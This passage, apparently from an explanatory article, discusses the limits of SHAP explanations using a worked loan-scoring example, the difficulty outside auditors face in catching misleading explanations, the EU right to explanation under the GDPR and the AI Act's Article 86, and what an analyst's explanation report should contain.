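If the lines are far apart, the plot of SHAP scores does not show how the prediction changes with age. If they are close together, the model behaves almost like a sum of separate effects in this region, and the doctor can read the plot as an approximate effect of age.

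The loan model shows why the position of the lines matters as well as the distance between them. Over all applicants, switching from a short loan to a long one changes the model's score by +0.6 or −0.6, so the lines are far apart. Among businesses alone, the change is always +0.6, so the lines coincide. But the SHAP score for the term rises by only 0.3, from −0.15 to +0.15, because the SHAP score for the applicant type rises by the other 0.3. A reader who checked only the distance between the lines would trust a SHAP plot that shows half the real effect.

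Günther and colleagues concede that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual card and hope someone will develop a simpler one. For complex models, the card will often show only that the scores don't support the conclusion the doctor wanted to draw.

### What an outsider can check

A card is only as trustworthy as the company that issues it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how an outside auditor, or a group of users who pool their information, could catch a provider that gives misleading explanations. The auditor collects decisions and their explanations and checks whether they are consistent. For example, if one applicant is told that the model approves every business with a long loan, but another business with a long loan is refused, the explanation is false.

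Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. The number depends on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a part of the data each one covers, and it can be very large when there are many features.

For example, suppose applicants have 30 independent features, each with two equally likely values, and every explanation is a rule that fixes 20 of them. A rule then applies to about one applicant in a million, so an auditor who sees only real applications needs about a million of them to test it once. Testing all the applicants' rules together helps, but among 1,000 applicants we would still expect only about one case in which somebody meets another person's rule. If each rule fixed only five features, one applicant in 32 would meet it.

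An auditor who can submit invented applications has an easier task, because they can generate as many as they like that satisfy a given rule. They still have to repeat this for every rule they check, and a dishonest provider might treat invented applications differently from real ones. A regulator could also require each explanation to cover a larger share of applicants, which would make false explanations easier to catch.

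Honest explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to audit the model itself. *XAudit* (2022) found that the worst-case number remained discouragingly high for some explanation methods, but that every type of explanation it tested significantly reduced the number in average-case experiments. It leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so these reductions may not hold when the auditor doesn't trust the provider.

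### What European law requires

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

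The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its model is complicated. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

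The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual or a direct query to the model can provide this explanation. The phrase "actually applied" also suggests that an explanation must be faithful to the deployed system, so one that is merely plausible, or that averages over retrained models, would be hard to defend.

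A company that claims a trade secret must still give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, someone affected by a decision can ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. These systems include credit scoring of individuals, but Article 86 excludes those listed for critical infrastructure. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can cover a loan officer's decision based on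 a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

As of December 2026, this right exists on paper but probably can't yet be used:

- The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and Article 86 is not among the provisions that lawmakers postponed.
- The amending regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For Annex III systems, they apply from 2 December 2027.
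- Until then, no system counts as high-risk, as the Council of the European Union noted in a working document during the negotiations. Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to.

Even after that date, the Act will not cover a high-risk system that was already in use unless its design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old loan model unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

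Neither the judgment nor Article 86 names an explanation method. A lender doesn't have to use SHAP, and attaching a SHAP chart isn't enough on its own to meet its duty. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help organizations comply, but no court or regulator has to accept them.

### What to include in a report

An analyst's report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the explanation and see its limits. The table gives an example for the refused business, whose Shapley values are −0.15 for the term, −0.15 for the applicant type and +0.10 for savings.

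| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did this business score 0.2 less than the average applicant? |
| Output | The score of 0.3, not the refusal |
| Reference data | All eight possible applicants, equally weighted |
| Settings | Marginal replacement, with every set of features evaluated |
| Faithfulness result | The three values reproduce 42% of the variation in the score over the eight sets of features. Adding the interaction of −0.3 between term and applicant type reproduces all of it |
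| Stability result | Reruns are identical because nothing is sampled. Retrained models were not tested |
| Conclusions not supported | That a long loan would add only 0.15 or 0.30 to the score (a direct query shows 0.6), that private applicants should also ask for long loans, or that long loans make businesses more likely to repay |

If a method uses sampling, the settings should also include the number of altered inputs, the random seed and, for LIME, the kernel width, and the stability entry should report the repeated runs. The last row is the most useful to a reader without technical training, if it lists the specific mistakes readers are likely to make with this explanation. The business would not have learned from a general warning about the limitations of explanations that asking for a long loan adds 0.6.
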